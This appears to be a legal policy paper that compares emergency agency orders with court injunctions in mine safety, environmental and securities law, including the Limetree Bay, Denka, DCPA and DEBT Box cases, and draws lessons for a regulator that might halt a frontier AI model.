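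Congress gave inspectors the power to withdraw miners from imminent danger in the 1952 coal mine law and extended it to other mines in 1966, according to *Inspections and Investigations*. By 1970, withdrawing miners was an established practice in one dangerous industry, whereas the OSHA proposal would have covered nearly every employer in the country. Mine inspectors also tend to know the places they regulate, because the law requires several visits a year to underground coal mines. Michaels estimated in 2010 that federal and state workplace safety agencies had about one inspector for every 60,000 workers. A regulator overseeing a handful of frontier developers would be more like MSHA than OSHA in this respect.

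Mine inspectors use their power routinely. GAO found that they issued 2,353 closure orders for imminent danger under an earlier mine safety law between January 1972 and September 1975. In fiscal year 1988, they used the power about 1,200 times in 97,217 inspections. Eiter and colleagues count 1,821 orders from 2010 through 2016 at metal and nonmetal mines alone, which exclude coal mines. California runs its own workplace safety program and gives its inspectors a similar power, which they used 72 times in about 18,600 inspections in fiscal year 1987.

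No comparable count exists for OSHA's court route. Crawford (1993), in *Occupational Safety and Health*, testified for GAO that OSHA had no data on how often imminent dangers arose or what resulted from its weaker authority. In 1990, OSHA also could not tell GAO how long it took to get such dangers fixed. One regional official said the agency could usually get an injunction within 24 hours, which is fast for a court but much slower than Daniels had promised. OSHA inspectors told GAO that workers had been hurt while the agency was still trying to get a danger removed. Almost 80 percent of the inspectors wanted the power to shut work down themselves.

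GAO took the mine and California figures as a sign that inspectors would not abuse the power. The figures do show restraint, and GAO pointed out that a shutdown may mean stopping a single machine with a missing guard. But a low rate of use does not show how many of the orders were justified. MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set*, which goes back to 2000, does not show this either, because it leaves out all orders that were later canceled.

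Most of these orders also involve easily recognized dangers. Eiter and colleagues sorted 797 of them and found that 65 percent involved a worker skipping one basic precaution, such as a safety harness. Only 19 percent required specialized knowledge, such as how wet rock behaves. Nearly all findings about a frontier model would require specialized knowledge, so mine inspectors' record is weak evidence of how often an AI regulator would be right.

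By 1993, 10 of the 21 states that ran their own workplace safety programs for private employers had given their inspectors more power over imminent dangers than OSHA had. According to GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1992), a bill in Congress would have let OSHA impose substantial new fines on any employer who refused to fix an imminent danger or move workers away from it. OSHA would still have needed a court order to force an employer to act.

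## What does environmental law show about the two routes?

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces several laws that have their own emergency sections, and Congress chose different routes in different laws. The agency has issued summary orders under some, gone to court under others, and sometimes had a choice between the two.

### Five emergency powers

Three of the laws in the table deal with pollution and waste. The Clean Air Act covers what companies release into the air, the Superfund law covers places contaminated with hazardous substances, and the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act covers how businesses store, treat and dispose of waste. The last two laws in the table regulate products, namely industrial chemicals and pesticides.

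| Law and section | Danger it covers | Can EPA ask a court to act? | Can EPA issue its own order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 303 | Air pollution that is presenting an imminent and substantial endangerment | Yes | Yes, if a lawsuit would be too slow; the order lapses after 60 days unless EPA sues |
| Superfund law, section 106 | A release of a hazardous substance that may present such an endangerment | Yes | Yes, after telling the state |
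| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, section 7003 | Waste that may present such an endangerment | Yes | Yes, after telling the state |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 7 | A chemical that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury | Yes | No |
| Federal pesticide law, section 6(c) | A pesticide that is an imminent hazard while EPA works to cancel it | No | Yes; the maker can have a hearing first, except in an emergency |

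None of these sections requires EPA to prove that a company broke a rule, because the danger itself is the basis for the legal claim. A similar law for AI would remove the main obstacle to getting a court injunction today, which is the need to find some other law that the developer is breaking.

The word "may" in the Superfund and waste laws also matters. If an official sees a one-in-twenty chance that a model will cause deaths in a hospital, that risk is probably too low for the *Winter* test, but the official could at least argue that the model "may" present an endangerment.

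EPA has the least freedom over industrial chemicals. It can ask a federal court to seize a dangerous chemical or restrict the companies that make it, but it cannot order an emergency halt itself. It has more freedom over pesticides, because nobody may sell one in the United States until EPA registers it, which works much like a license. EPA can suspend the registration during the slower process of canceling it.

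The 1970 version of section 303 of the Clean Air Act allowed EPA only to sue over dangerous air pollution, and only if state and local authorities had not acted, according to George Washington University's *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses*. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* record two later changes. In 1977, Congress let EPA issue its own order if a lawsuit could not protect people promptly, but the order lasted only 24 hours unless EPA sued. This saved EPA little work, because its lawyers still had to prepare a lawsuit that day. In 1990, Congress extended the period to 60 days. If EPA sues in that time, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court allows. Before issuing an order, EPA must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that its information is accurate.

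### Limetree Bay: an order within two days

The Limetree Bay oil refinery on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, stopped processing oil in 2012. On February 1, 2021, an investor announced that it was producing again. Three days later its flare, a 230-foot tower that burns off waste gas, sprayed a mist of oil and water over a nearby neighborhood. Many people there drink rainwater collected from their roofs. EPA's *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021) reported that 70 of the first 135 household tanks with test results were contaminated.

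In late April, the gas going into the flare contained up to 565 times the permitted concentration of hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas that smells of rotten eggs. Three schools sent their students home. In early May, schools closed again because of the smell, and an EPA emergency official who drove past the refinery felt sick for the rest of the afternoon. On May 12, flames engulfed the top of the flare and oil fell on a second neighborhood.

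The director of EPA's Caribbean division signed an order under section 303 at 12:43 p.m. on May 14, about 45 hours after the fire began. The head of EPA had delegated the power to a regional administrator, who had passed it on to the director, so nobody in Washington had to sign. The order took effect at once and required Limetree to keep the refinery closed, hire EPA-approved independent auditors, and, within 56 days, submit a plan to fix the problems they found. Limetree risked penalties of up to $48,762 a day for each violation.

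Limetree had already suspended production on the evening of the fire, and the next day it told EPA that it was shutting down its processing units for an unknown length of time. The order therefore did not stop the refinery, but it took the decision to restart away from the company. A restart was a reasonable concern, because Limetree had also stopped in early April and was running again by April 19.

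EPA also looks slower if its response is timed from an earlier date. Its order came 99 days after the first spray of oil and three weeks after the worst hydrogen sulfide reading. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2021), the flare gas exceeded the limit for more than half of the refinery's operating time in February alone. EPA learned of two other large releases, from December and January, only after it issued the order.

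Section 303 allows an order only where a lawsuit could not protect people promptly. EPA addressed this requirement in one sentence, where it said that waiting for a lawsuit was not practicable but did not estimate how long a court would take. Limetree later reached an agreement with the government, so no judge had to decide whether that sentence was enough.

The government sued on July 12, one day before the order would have lapsed. It needed the court because the order required Limetree to write a repair plan but not to carry it out. Once the order expired, the company could have restarted without warning. In an agreement also filed on July 12, Limetree promised to get EPA's approval before restarting the refinery or purging gas from the equipment, as the Justice Department announced.

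Purging had become an issue because Limetree announced in June that it was preparing for an extended shutdown. In a letter of June 24, EPA (2021) questioned whether the damaged flare could burn the purged gas safely. Limetree never reopened the refinery. New owners won it at a bankruptcy auction in December 2021, according to EPA's *Limetree Bay Terminals and Limetree Bay Refining, LLC*.

### Denka: two years without a ruling

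EPA used section 303 again in 2023, this time by going to court. Denka Performance Elastomer made neoprene, the synthetic rubber in wetsuits, at a plant in LaPlace, Louisiana. The plant released chloroprene, which EPA had classified in 2010 as a likely human carcinogen. According to EPA's *LaPlace, Louisiana*, a national screening study that the agency released in December 2015 estimated unexpectedly high levels of chloroprene in the town.

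Denka cut its emissions by 85 percent after a 2017 settlement with the state. But average concentrations around the plant still ranged from 0.4 to 2.9 micrograms per cubic meter after April 2018, according to *DOJ sues Denka, DuPont over Louisiana plant emissions*, from the regulatory news service AgencyIQ. Monitors reportedly found up to 14 times the level EPA recommended. More than 300 young children attended a school about 450 feet from the plant.

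The federal government sued Denka on February 28, 2023, more than seven years after the screening study. It did not seek a temporary restraining order, but on March 20 it asked for a preliminary injunction that would require Denka to install significant pollution controls, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against Denka Performance Elastomer*.

Denka wanted time to examine the government's evidence, and the court gave it some. In April a magistrate judge let the company question four of the government's experts under oath. Judge Carl Barbier moved the date for considering the injunction from June to August and later to September, according to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. Denka filed its written response in July with 41 exhibits, including the Limetree order. On September 27, 191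 days after the government's request, Barbier decided to combine the injunction hearing with a full trial.

He set the trial for March 11, 2024, but it never took place. In February the government asked for a postponement, and Barbier granted one until EPA published a new rule on emissions from such plants (Barbier, 2024, *Minute Entry*). EPA published the rule in May and gave Denka until October to comply, but a federal appeals court in New Orleans then intervened in the company's favor (E&E News, *Court stymies EPA enforcement push at ‘Cancer Alley’ plant*). Barbier put the lawsuit on hold in July (Reilly, 2024, *EPA suit against high-profile chemical plant delayed*) and partly reopened it on October 8.

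The new Trump administration dropped the case on March 7, 2025, and Barbier dismissed it three days later. He had never ruled on the request for a preliminary injunction, which had been pending for 721 days. The Justice Department said his decision to wait for a trial effectively denied the request.

The dispute was mostly about what counts as an emergency. Denka cited a cancer risk of 5 in 10,000 for someone who breathed its emissions continuously for 70 years, and argued that this was not an imminent endangerment (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Denka Performance Elastomer, LLC*). It also challenged the science behind EPA's 2010 assessment. The Justice Department had put the usual ceiling for acceptable risk at 1 in 10,000 in its complaint, and argued that childhood exposure matters especially. On that view, a two-year wait was worse for the children at the school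 than a 70-year average suggests.

When the department dropped the case, it took a position close to Denka's. It said that the government had stretched the law and pointed out that the complaint did not accuse the plant of breaking any air quality standard. Section 303 does not require such a violation, but a judge asked to treat a slow danger as an emergency will naturally want to know why the government has not written a rule against it.

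Denka stopped production in May 2025. According to European Rubber Journal's *Denka records €100m extraordinary loss, halts US chloroprene rubber production*, the company blamed rising costs, staffing problems and falling output, and attributed the lower output partly to restrictions connected with its pollution controls. In July 2026, Denka agreed to pay $996,703 to settle claims about its handling of chloroprene waste. In announcing the settlement, EPA (2026) called the plant's emissions "excessive and dangerous" but still described the legal theory of the 2023 lawsuit as improper.

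The choice of route explains only part of the difference between the two cases. At Limetree, people could see the oil and had fallen ill, and the company had already stopped. At Denka, the harm would emerge over decades, the company fought hard, and the government asked for some of the delay. Nobody asked Judge Barbier to act within days, so the case does not show how fast he could have acted. An agency order would not have avoided the argument either, because it would have lapsed after 60 days unless EPA sued, and the same experts would then have testified before a judge.

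The route did affect whether each facility operated in the meantime. Limetree's refinery stayed closed while EPA prepared its case, whereas Denka's plant kept running while the court considered the government's request. The delay also gave Denka a chance to question the government's experts, which Limetree did not have before EPA issued its order.

### DCPA: a fast power and a slow agency

The pesticide law lets EPA take a product off the market in a day, but the agency took more than eleven years to use that power on DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal. Farmers used it on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. The European Union stopped allowing it in 2009.

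In January 2013, EPA told AMVAC, the only company that made DCPA for the American market, to submit more than 20 studies. One was to test whether the chemical affected the thyroid glands of pregnant animals and their young. The studies were due by 2016, but AMVAC failed to submit some and EPA found others inadequate. EPA did not start proceedings to suspend the product over the missing data until April 2022. AMVAC delivered the thyroid study that August.

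In its May 2023 assessment, EPA estimated that a pregnant woman who handled DCPA could receive 4 to 20 times the dose safe for her fetus. Changes in a fetus's thyroid hormones can lead to low birth weight and impaired brain development. EPA suspended DCPA that August because data were still missing, then lifted the suspension in November once AMVAC had supplied enough. It also considered safeguards the company proposed and decided they would not work.

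On August 6, 2024, EPA issued an emergency order that immediately stopped all sales and use without a prior hearing. The agency had not used this power in almost 40 years. AMVAC soon gave up its remaining registrations, and EPA canceled them in October.

The order took effect immediately. The delay came earlier, partly because the company was slow to produce evidence and partly because EPA was slow to insist on it. After EPA received the thyroid study, it took about two more years to act. Going to court would not have saved much of this time, because the government's lawyers would have needed the same study to persuade a judge. An AI agency that could halt a model within an hour could face a similar delay if it had to wait for the developer's own safety tests and had no quick way to compel them.

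### Can penalties force a company to obey without a hearing?

Superfund orders usually require a company to clean up a contaminated site, which can cost many millions of dollars. General Electric (GE), which had received at least 68 of these orders, argued that heavy penalties, combined with the law's bar on early court challenges, violated its right to due process.

GE said it had two bad choices. If it obeyed a cleanup order, it would spend the money before any hearing, although it could ask for reimbursement afterwards. If it refused, it would have to wait until EPA chose to sue. Meanwhile, it could run up penalties that had reached $37,500 a day by 2010, and it might also owe punitive damages of up to three times what the government spent on the cleanup. GE argued that no sensible company would take that risk, so the penalties forced companies to obey without a hearing.

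EPA's record seemed to support this, since companies had refused to comply with only around 4 percent of the roughly 1,700 such orders it had issued. GE also argued that the orders harmed companies as soon as EPA issued them, by lowering their share prices and raising their borrowing costs.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected these arguments in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010). A company could get a hearing before it spent anything, the court reasoned, by refusing to comply and making EPA sue. Refusing was a real option because the penalties were not automatic. A judge would first have to find that the order was proper and that the company had willfully refused without sufficient cause. Even then, the judge could decide to impose no fine, so a company with a reasonable, good-faith objection had some protection.

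The low rate of refusal did not persuade the court either. Companies might comply because they fear the penalties, but they might also comply because most of the orders are justified, and a low rate is consistent with both explanations. The court also held that indirect damage to GE's share price was not a loss of property that entitled the company to a hearing first.

This reasoning gives weaker support to an emergency power over AI, because the court upheld the system partly on the ground that a company could refuse an order and wait for a judge. If a company refuses to clean up a site, EPA can hire contractors to do the work and send the company the bill. But an agency cannot easily switch off a developer's model itself, so the model might keep running until a court acted. Raising the penalties would make refusal less likely, but it would also strengthen GE's unsuccessful argument against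 the system. The government would then have to rely more on the older rule from *North American Cold Storage* and *Hodel*, which allows it to act before a hearing in a real emergency.

In *TVA v. Whitman* (2003), another federal appeals court had been much less tolerant. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, had carried out large projects at several coal-fired plants. EPA believed TVA needed permits for this work and ordered it to get them and install pollution controls. The agency used its ordinary power to order compliance with the Clean Air Act, rather than the emergency power in section 303.

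The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that the penalties for disobeying such an order were unconstitutional. EPA could issue an order on the basis of any information available to it. As the court read the law, a company could then face heavy fines, and its managers could go to prison, for disobeying the order even if nobody had proved the violation that led to it. TVA was therefore free to ignore the order, and EPA would have to prove in court that TVA had broken the law.

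Both courts asked whether a judge would examine the government's case before anyone was punished. A judge would do so under the Superfund law, but under the Clean Air Act, as the Eleventh Circuit understood it, a judge might ask only whether the company had disobeyed the order. A law that let an agency halt an AI model could avoid this problem by allowing penalties only after a court finds that the order was valid.

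Companies also have more ways to get to court than they did in 2003. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge a Clean Water Act order without waiting for EPA to sue them. The order required them to restore land that EPA considered a protected wetland. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act and did not decide whether the order violated due process.

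### What carries over to AI

Limetree's flare had a meter on it, and a federal regulation had already set the limit at 162 parts per million, so anyone could compare the reading with the limit during the emergency. A laboratory might report that an AI model helped with 40 of 100 requests for help attacking a hospital, but there is no settled rule about which requests to use or how many successes are too many. An agency could choose a test and a threshold in advance, which would help on either route by giving officials a clear basis for an order and judges a firm standard to check the evidence against.

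Numbers would not settle every dispute. In the Denka case, the government had years of air measurements and a published estimate of the cancer risk, but the two sides still disagreed about the science and the meaning of "imminent". A government that wants to stop a company from training a more capable model because of what that model might do later should expect a similar dispute, with even less to measure.

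Pollution can also be easier for outsiders to notice than harm done with AI. More than a hundred people on St. Croix complained about the smell from the refinery in early May. Hospital staff whose computers stop working usually cannot tell whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one.

Environmental and AI regulators both depend heavily on what companies tell them. On May 5, Limetree announced on Facebook that its equipment was operating normally, but that night it reported to regulators that it had exceeded the hydrogen sulfide limit. It had never turned on the five air monitors that its permit required around the site, so EPA had to hire an expert to model how much sulfur dioxide had reached people nearby. Before an emergency began, an AI agency would need access to the developer's records and its own means of testing the AI model.

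A hosted AI model is much easier to turn off than a refinery. The Justice Department believed that Limetree's flare kept releasing pollution until May 25 or 26, almost two weeks after the company suspended production. Deciding a few hours sooner matters more for a hosted model, because its developer can take it offline in minutes. But the developer can turn it back on just as quickly, so the most useful part of the Limetree order for AI may be its conditions for restarting.

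EPA required Limetree's auditors to be independent of the company. They could not have worked for it in the previous three years, could not accept other work from it for three years afterwards, and had to send their findings to EPA and the company at the same time. An AI agency could set the same conditions for the people who retest a halted model, but it might have trouble finding enough people who meet them, because experts in testing frontier models often work for the developers or recently did.

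## What does securities law show about the two routes?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can also take either route. It usually asks a judge to freeze the money of suspected fraudsters, and it uses its own orders to stop trading. Courts have found that the SEC misused both kinds of power, each time after the orders had been in force for months.

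### Four ways to stop something quickly

| Power | When the SEC can use it | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court TRO or injunction | Somebody is breaking securities law or is about to | Anyone the SEC can sue, and those who knowingly help them | 14 days for a TRO without notice, unless extended; an injunction can last until the case ends | Ask the judge to lift it |
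| Trading suspension | In the SEC's opinion, the public interest and investors' protection require it | Brokers, dealers and exchange members | 10 business days for one stock; 90 calendar days for the whole market | Go to a federal appeals court |
| Market emergency order | A major disturbance threatens the securities markets | Anyone whose activity the SEC or an exchange regulates | 10 business days, or up to 30 calendar days with an extension | Go to a federal appeals court |
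| Temporary cease-and-desist order | A violation is likely to cause serious harm before the SEC's own proceeding ends | Brokers, investment advisers and certain other financial firms, and people associated with them | Until that proceeding ends | Ask the SEC first, then a federal district court |

The SEC's power to go to court has the widest reach. Under section 21(d) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC can sue any person who is violating the act or is about to. A judge can then grant a temporary restraining order or an injunction "upon a proper showing".

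A trading suspension requires the least evidence. Section 12(k) of the same act lets the SEC stop trading in a stock if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require this. It does not have to find that anyone broke the law. The order binds brokers, dealers and exchange members, who may not trade the stock while it lasts, so the SEC does not need the cooperation of the company that issued the stock. A law on AI could similarly make a halt order bind the cloud companies that rent computers to a developer, although that would not help with a developer that runs its own data centers.

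An investor who thinks the SEC made a mistake has little chance of stopping a suspension in time. The appeals court considers only the information the SEC had when it acted. It cannot even pause the order unless a panel of judges holds a hearing and finds that the SEC acted arbitrarily or otherwise unlawfully, and by then the ten days may be over.

Even a short trading suspension can do permanent damage. In July 2026, two members of Congress asked the SEC to suspend trading in Chinese companies when the government adds them to certain national security lists. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks* (2026) warned that a suspension could become "a practical death sentence for a stock". Halting an AI model could also do lasting damage to its developer's business. A hospital that moves its scheduling software to a competitor's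 model during a ten-day halt may not move it back.

Congress required more people to approve a broader halt. The SEC can suspend trading in one stock on its own, but it can close the whole market only after it notifies the President and he replies that he does not disapprove. It must also consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the regulator of futures markets if there is time. An AI law could likewise let one official suspend a few accounts but require a second official's approval to shut down a model that millions of people use.

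In a market emergency, the SEC can change or suspend almost any rule or activity it regulates without the usual public comment period. The President can cancel the order. After the September 11 attacks, a bill described in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001) would have let these orders last up to 90 calendar days in some circumstances. In 2004, Congress set the limit at 30 calendar days.

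The SEC's closest equivalent to a court's TRO is the temporary cease-and-desist order. Section 21C of the act lets the SEC order a firm to stop a violation that is likely to cause "significant harm to investors" or a significant loss of assets before the agency can finish its case. The SEC can issue the order without a hearing if a prior hearing would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. The order takes effect when the firm receives it. The firm then has ten days to request a hearing before the SEC, and it cannot go to court until the SEC has ruled.

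Data on how often the SEC uses any of these powers is hard to find. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 456 enforcement actions but doesn't count TROs, asset freezes, suspensions or temporary orders separately. In 2023, an SEC lawyer certified to a court that the agency's Salt Lake City office had obtained emergency or ex parte relief in Utah at least seven times in ten years. The frequency may differ at other offices.

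### Why the SEC asks a court to freeze money

The SEC can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order without notice, and the law expressly mentions preventing the loss of assets. The order could therefore be a convenient way to freeze money, but it can be used only against certain kinds of financial firms, such as brokers and investment advisers, and the people associated with them. Someone who sells shares in a nonexistent gold mine through a website may not be covered.

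When Congress faced a similar problem in 2002, it chose the court route instead of extending the power to everyone. If the SEC is investigating a public company and thinks the company is about to make unusually large payments to its executives, it can ask a federal judge to order the money held in a separate account. The order lasts 45 days, or up to 90 with an extension, and can last longer if the SEC brings charges in that time.

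A court can also act against anyone who holds the money. The SEC often sues "relief defendants", people it does not accuse of wrongdoing but who may have received proceeds of the alleged violation. Unlike the SEC, a court can hold a bank in contempt for knowingly helping a customer get around an asset freeze. The judge can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a business on the court's behalf.

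A temporary cease-and-desist order is also not much use to the SEC if it plans to try the case in court. The agency can issue one only if it has started an administrative proceeding, which is a case it decides itself. According to Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Decision in SEC v. Jarkesy Limits the SEC's Ability*, the SEC has taken virtually all of its contested cases to federal court since 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC had improperly appointed its in-house judges.

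An AI law modeled on section 303 of the Clean Air Act could avoid this problem. Under that section, EPA can issue an emergency order without first starting an administrative proceeding, and it can then sue to keep the restrictions in place, as it did at Limetree.

### A ten-day order that lasted more than a year

In November 1973, the SEC suspended trading in the shares of Canadian Javelin, a mining company. The law allowed a suspension of up to ten days, but the SEC kept issuing a new order each time the previous one expired, until January 1975. It did the same from April 1975 to May 1976, according to OpenJurist's *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

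Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares, sued the SEC and argued his own case before the U.S. Supreme Court. The SEC's lawyer told the Court that the agency made a "separate and fresh review" of the facts each time, rather than simply extending an old order.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sloan, holding that the SEC could not issue consecutive suspensions based on a single set of circumstances, however often it reconsidered them. To stop trading for longer, the SEC could already suspend a stock's registration for up to 12 months, but only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. By renewing the ten-day orders, it had stopped trading for more than a year without that hearing. Justice Brennan wrote separately to call the SEC's use of the power "flagrantly abusive".

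The short orders also made it harder to get a court to intervene. The suspensions had ended by the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, and courts normally refuse to decide a dispute that is already over. The Court made an exception because the SEC was reasonably likely to suspend the stock again, and any new orders would also expire before a court could review them properly.

An expiry date on an AI halt would therefore protect a developer only if the law also restricted renewals. After *Sloan*, an agency would probably need new facts to repeat an order unless Congress clearly allowed extensions, as it has for market emergencies. But new facts might be easy to find, because developers update their models often and an agency could argue that each new version presented new circumstances. Congress could prevent this by capping the total length of halts based on the same danger, after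 which the agency would have to hold a hearing or go to court.

### The 2008 ban on short selling

The SEC made its best-known use of the market emergency power during the financial crisis. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the SEC feared that short sellers were driving down other financial companies' share prices and weakening public confidence in those companies. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. On September 18, the SEC banned short selling in 799 financial stocks, with immediate effect.

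The SEC had to start correcting the order almost immediately. It made an exception for dealers who needed to sell short to offer stock options to customers. It also let the stock exchanges decide which companies belonged on the list, and they added some that are not usually considered banks, such as General Electric. The SEC extended the order beyond its original ten business days, and the ban ended on October 8, shortly after Congress passed a bank rescue law.

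Economists could later judge the ban's effects by comparing the banned stocks with similar stocks that traders could still sell short. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, found that short selling in the larger banned stocks fell by about 77 percent. But those stocks became more expensive to trade, and their prices swung more during the day. It is harder to tell whether the ban supported share prices, because news of the government's rescue plan came out at about the same time.

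Other countries introduced similar bans on different dates and for different stocks, which allowed a broader comparison. Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, found that the bans made stocks harder to trade and prices slower to reflect new information. The bans did not support prices, except possibly for American financial stocks. Christopher Cox, who had led the SEC during the ban, had already said by the end of 2008 that the costs seemed to outweigh the benefits and that the SEC would not do it again.

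The ban shows that an agency with specialist staff can still misjudge what an emergency order will do. But the SEC acted during an extraordinary panic, so the ban is not a fair test of how often agencies are wrong. An agency that halted an AI model might find it even harder to learn from the experience. If nobody attacked a hospital while the model was off, officials could not easily tell whether the halt had prevented an attack.

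### DEBT Box: an order based on false information

The SEC's Salt Lake City office sued Digital Licensing, a cryptocurrency company known as DEBT Box, on July 26, 2023. The company sold "node software licenses" that supposedly let customers mine digital assets, according to Fortune (2024), and the SEC alleged a fraud of nearly $50 million. The SEC named 18 defendants, including iX Global, a business that promoted the licenses. It filed the complaint under seal and asked for an ex parte TRO to freeze the defendants' assets, claiming they were moving investors' money to the United Arab Emirates.

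Judge Robert Shelby held a hearing two days later with only the SEC present. His later account in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing Inc* (2024) shows that he nearly refused the SEC's request. The SEC had argued that it needed to show only that it would probably win and that the defendants would probably break the law again. Shelby told its lawyers that they had to meet the ordinary four-factor test, as the Supreme Court would tell the NLRB a year later in *Starbucks*. Their written request had not argued irreparable harm, which is one of the four factors.

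After a recess, the SEC's trial lawyer said that the defendants had closed around 33 bank accounts in the previous 48 hours. Shelby considered this the most important evidence of irreparable harm, because it suggested that the money was disappearing while he deliberated. He granted the TRO, froze the assets and put a receiver in charge of DEBT Box.

In fact, nobody had closed an account in those 48 hours, or at any other time that July. The defendants had lost 24 accounts over a longer period. Banks had closed at least half of them, and the SEC had no evidence that the defendants had closed the rest.

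The SEC later blamed a misunderstanding. Shortly before the hearing, its staff had phoned banks and heard about closed accounts, not realizing that the SEC already knew about those closures. During the recess, an investigating attorney told the trial lawyer about the calls, and the trial lawyer then described the closures, rather than the calls, as recent. The investigating attorney noticed the mistake immediately but did not correct it. The SEC said she had little courtroom experience, did not want to interrupt, and thought the point did not matter.

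The written request had problems of its own:

- The SEC said that iX Global had closed its main accounts in June and taken out more than $720,000. The bank had closed them, and iX Global had put the money in a credit union in Utah.
- The SEC quoted a DEBT Box executive's statement on YouTube that the company had moved its operations to Abu Dhabi. He was answering a viewer's question about regulation, and the video did not show that anyone was moving investors' money.
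- The SEC pointed to $1.35 million that iX Global had sent to a company in the Emirates. The last of those transfers was in December 2022, seven months before the hearing.

The SEC's own exhibits showed the date of the last transfer and the deposit in Utah, but no defendant was at the hearing to point this out.

Shelby renewed the TRO five times. In the first four orders, he wrote that he expected to renew it unless somebody objected, and nobody did until September 12, 46 days after the hearing. Two groups of defendants then asked him to lift the freeze and explained what had really happened to the accounts. By then the SEC's trial lawyer had learned that his statement was wrong, but the SEC did not admit this in its written response. It argued that the defendants had drained some accounts, and claimed that this was consistent with what the lawyer had told the judge. Shelby lifted the order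 on October 6, after 70 days.

In March 2024, Judge Shelby of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah found that the SEC had acted in bad faith and called its conduct "a gross abuse of the power entrusted to it by Congress". The SEC had apologized for presenting its inferences as facts, but said it had not meant to mislead him. Shelby ordered it to pay the legal costs arising from the temporary restraining order and the receivership. In a second order, on May 28, he set the total at $1,821,824.11. The largest share, $746,941.86, went to the receiver and his team.

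None of this money compensated the defendants for lost business, although iX Global had asked for that. A similar sanction is unlikely to compensate a developer for sales lost because of an improper TRO. Shelby stressed that he had not decided whether DEBT Box had defrauded anyone. He later dismissed the case, according to Buchalter, a law firm that represented one of the defendants. The SEC also announced that it was closing its Salt Lake City office.

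### What a judge can check alone

Shelby caught the SEC's legal error because he could look up the law himself. But he could not phone the banks, so he depended on the SEC for the facts and had no way to check its most persuasive claim that afternoon.

A judge who heard only the government's side of the Friday case would have the same difficulty. The company might know that the laboratory had tested an older version of the model or used a research account with some safeguards switched off. The government's lawyers might not know this, and with the company absent, probably nobody else at the hearing would mention it.

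A judge can reduce the risk without much delay. Shelby could have asked the person who phoned the banks to testify under oath about the calls. In the Friday case, the judge could call the engineer who ran the tests and ask which version of the model the laboratory had used, how often the attack worked, and what result would have changed the engineer's mind. The judge could also ask the government's lawyers to separate what they know from what they infer. The judge would still need to hear from the company, and should schedule a hearing within a day or two of issuing the order.

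A frontier developer would be less likely than the DEBT Box defendants to let 46 days pass without objecting. The freeze left those defendants short of money, and many of them were individuals or small companies. A large AI company would probably have its lawyers ask the judge the next morning to lift the order.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Judge Hammers SEC for Lying to Get an Ex Parte TRO*, compared the case with lawsuits in which brand owners obtain ex parte orders against many online sellers at once. He argued that these plaintiffs, like the SEC, go to court often, cut corners on their investigations and cause serious harm when they get the facts wrong. An agency that regularly asks courts to halt AI projects could develop similar habits.

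The agency route would not necessarily have been safer. If the SEC had been able to freeze the assets itself, it might have acted on its staff's mistaken belief without a judge's review, and the defendants would have had to complain first to the SEC. On the court route, lawyers have a professional duty to correct false statements. In an ex parte hearing, they must also tell the judge about important facts that hurt their own case. Shelby could punish the SEC for ignoring those duties, though he did so almost eight months after he froze the money.

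### Why *Jarkesy* matters more for fines than for halts

An agency may need a jury to punish a company, even if it can stop the company without one. Chief Justice Roberts (2024) recounted in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC accused George Jarkesy and his firm of securities fraud in 2013. The agency tried the case before one of its own administrative law judges and imposed a $300,000 penalty, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024). A federal appeals court threw out the decision, and the Supreme Court agreed 6–3 that Jarkesy had a right to a jury trial.

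The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law". Historically, English common law courts used juries and could award money, while separate courts of equity issued injunctions without juries. Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and colleagues (2024) explain in *Supreme Court Holding That SEC Actions Seeking Civil Penalties for Securities Fraud* that the Supreme Court treated the SEC's penalty as a common law remedy because its purpose was to punish and deter. The SEC's fraud claim also closely resembled an old common law claim. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds The Seventh Amendment Entitles A Defendant To A Jury* (2024) quotes the majority's description of the case as "a common law suit in all but name".

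A temporary halt looks much more like an injunction. It does not take money from the company as punishment, and its purpose is to prevent harm while somebody works out the facts. *Jarkesy* therefore gives a developer only a weak argument against a short halt. That argument would be stronger if the agency kept a model off after the company had fixed the problem, because the halt would then start to look like a punishment. Patterson Belknap expected later cases to depend partly on whether an agency wants to punish somebody or restore the earlier situation.

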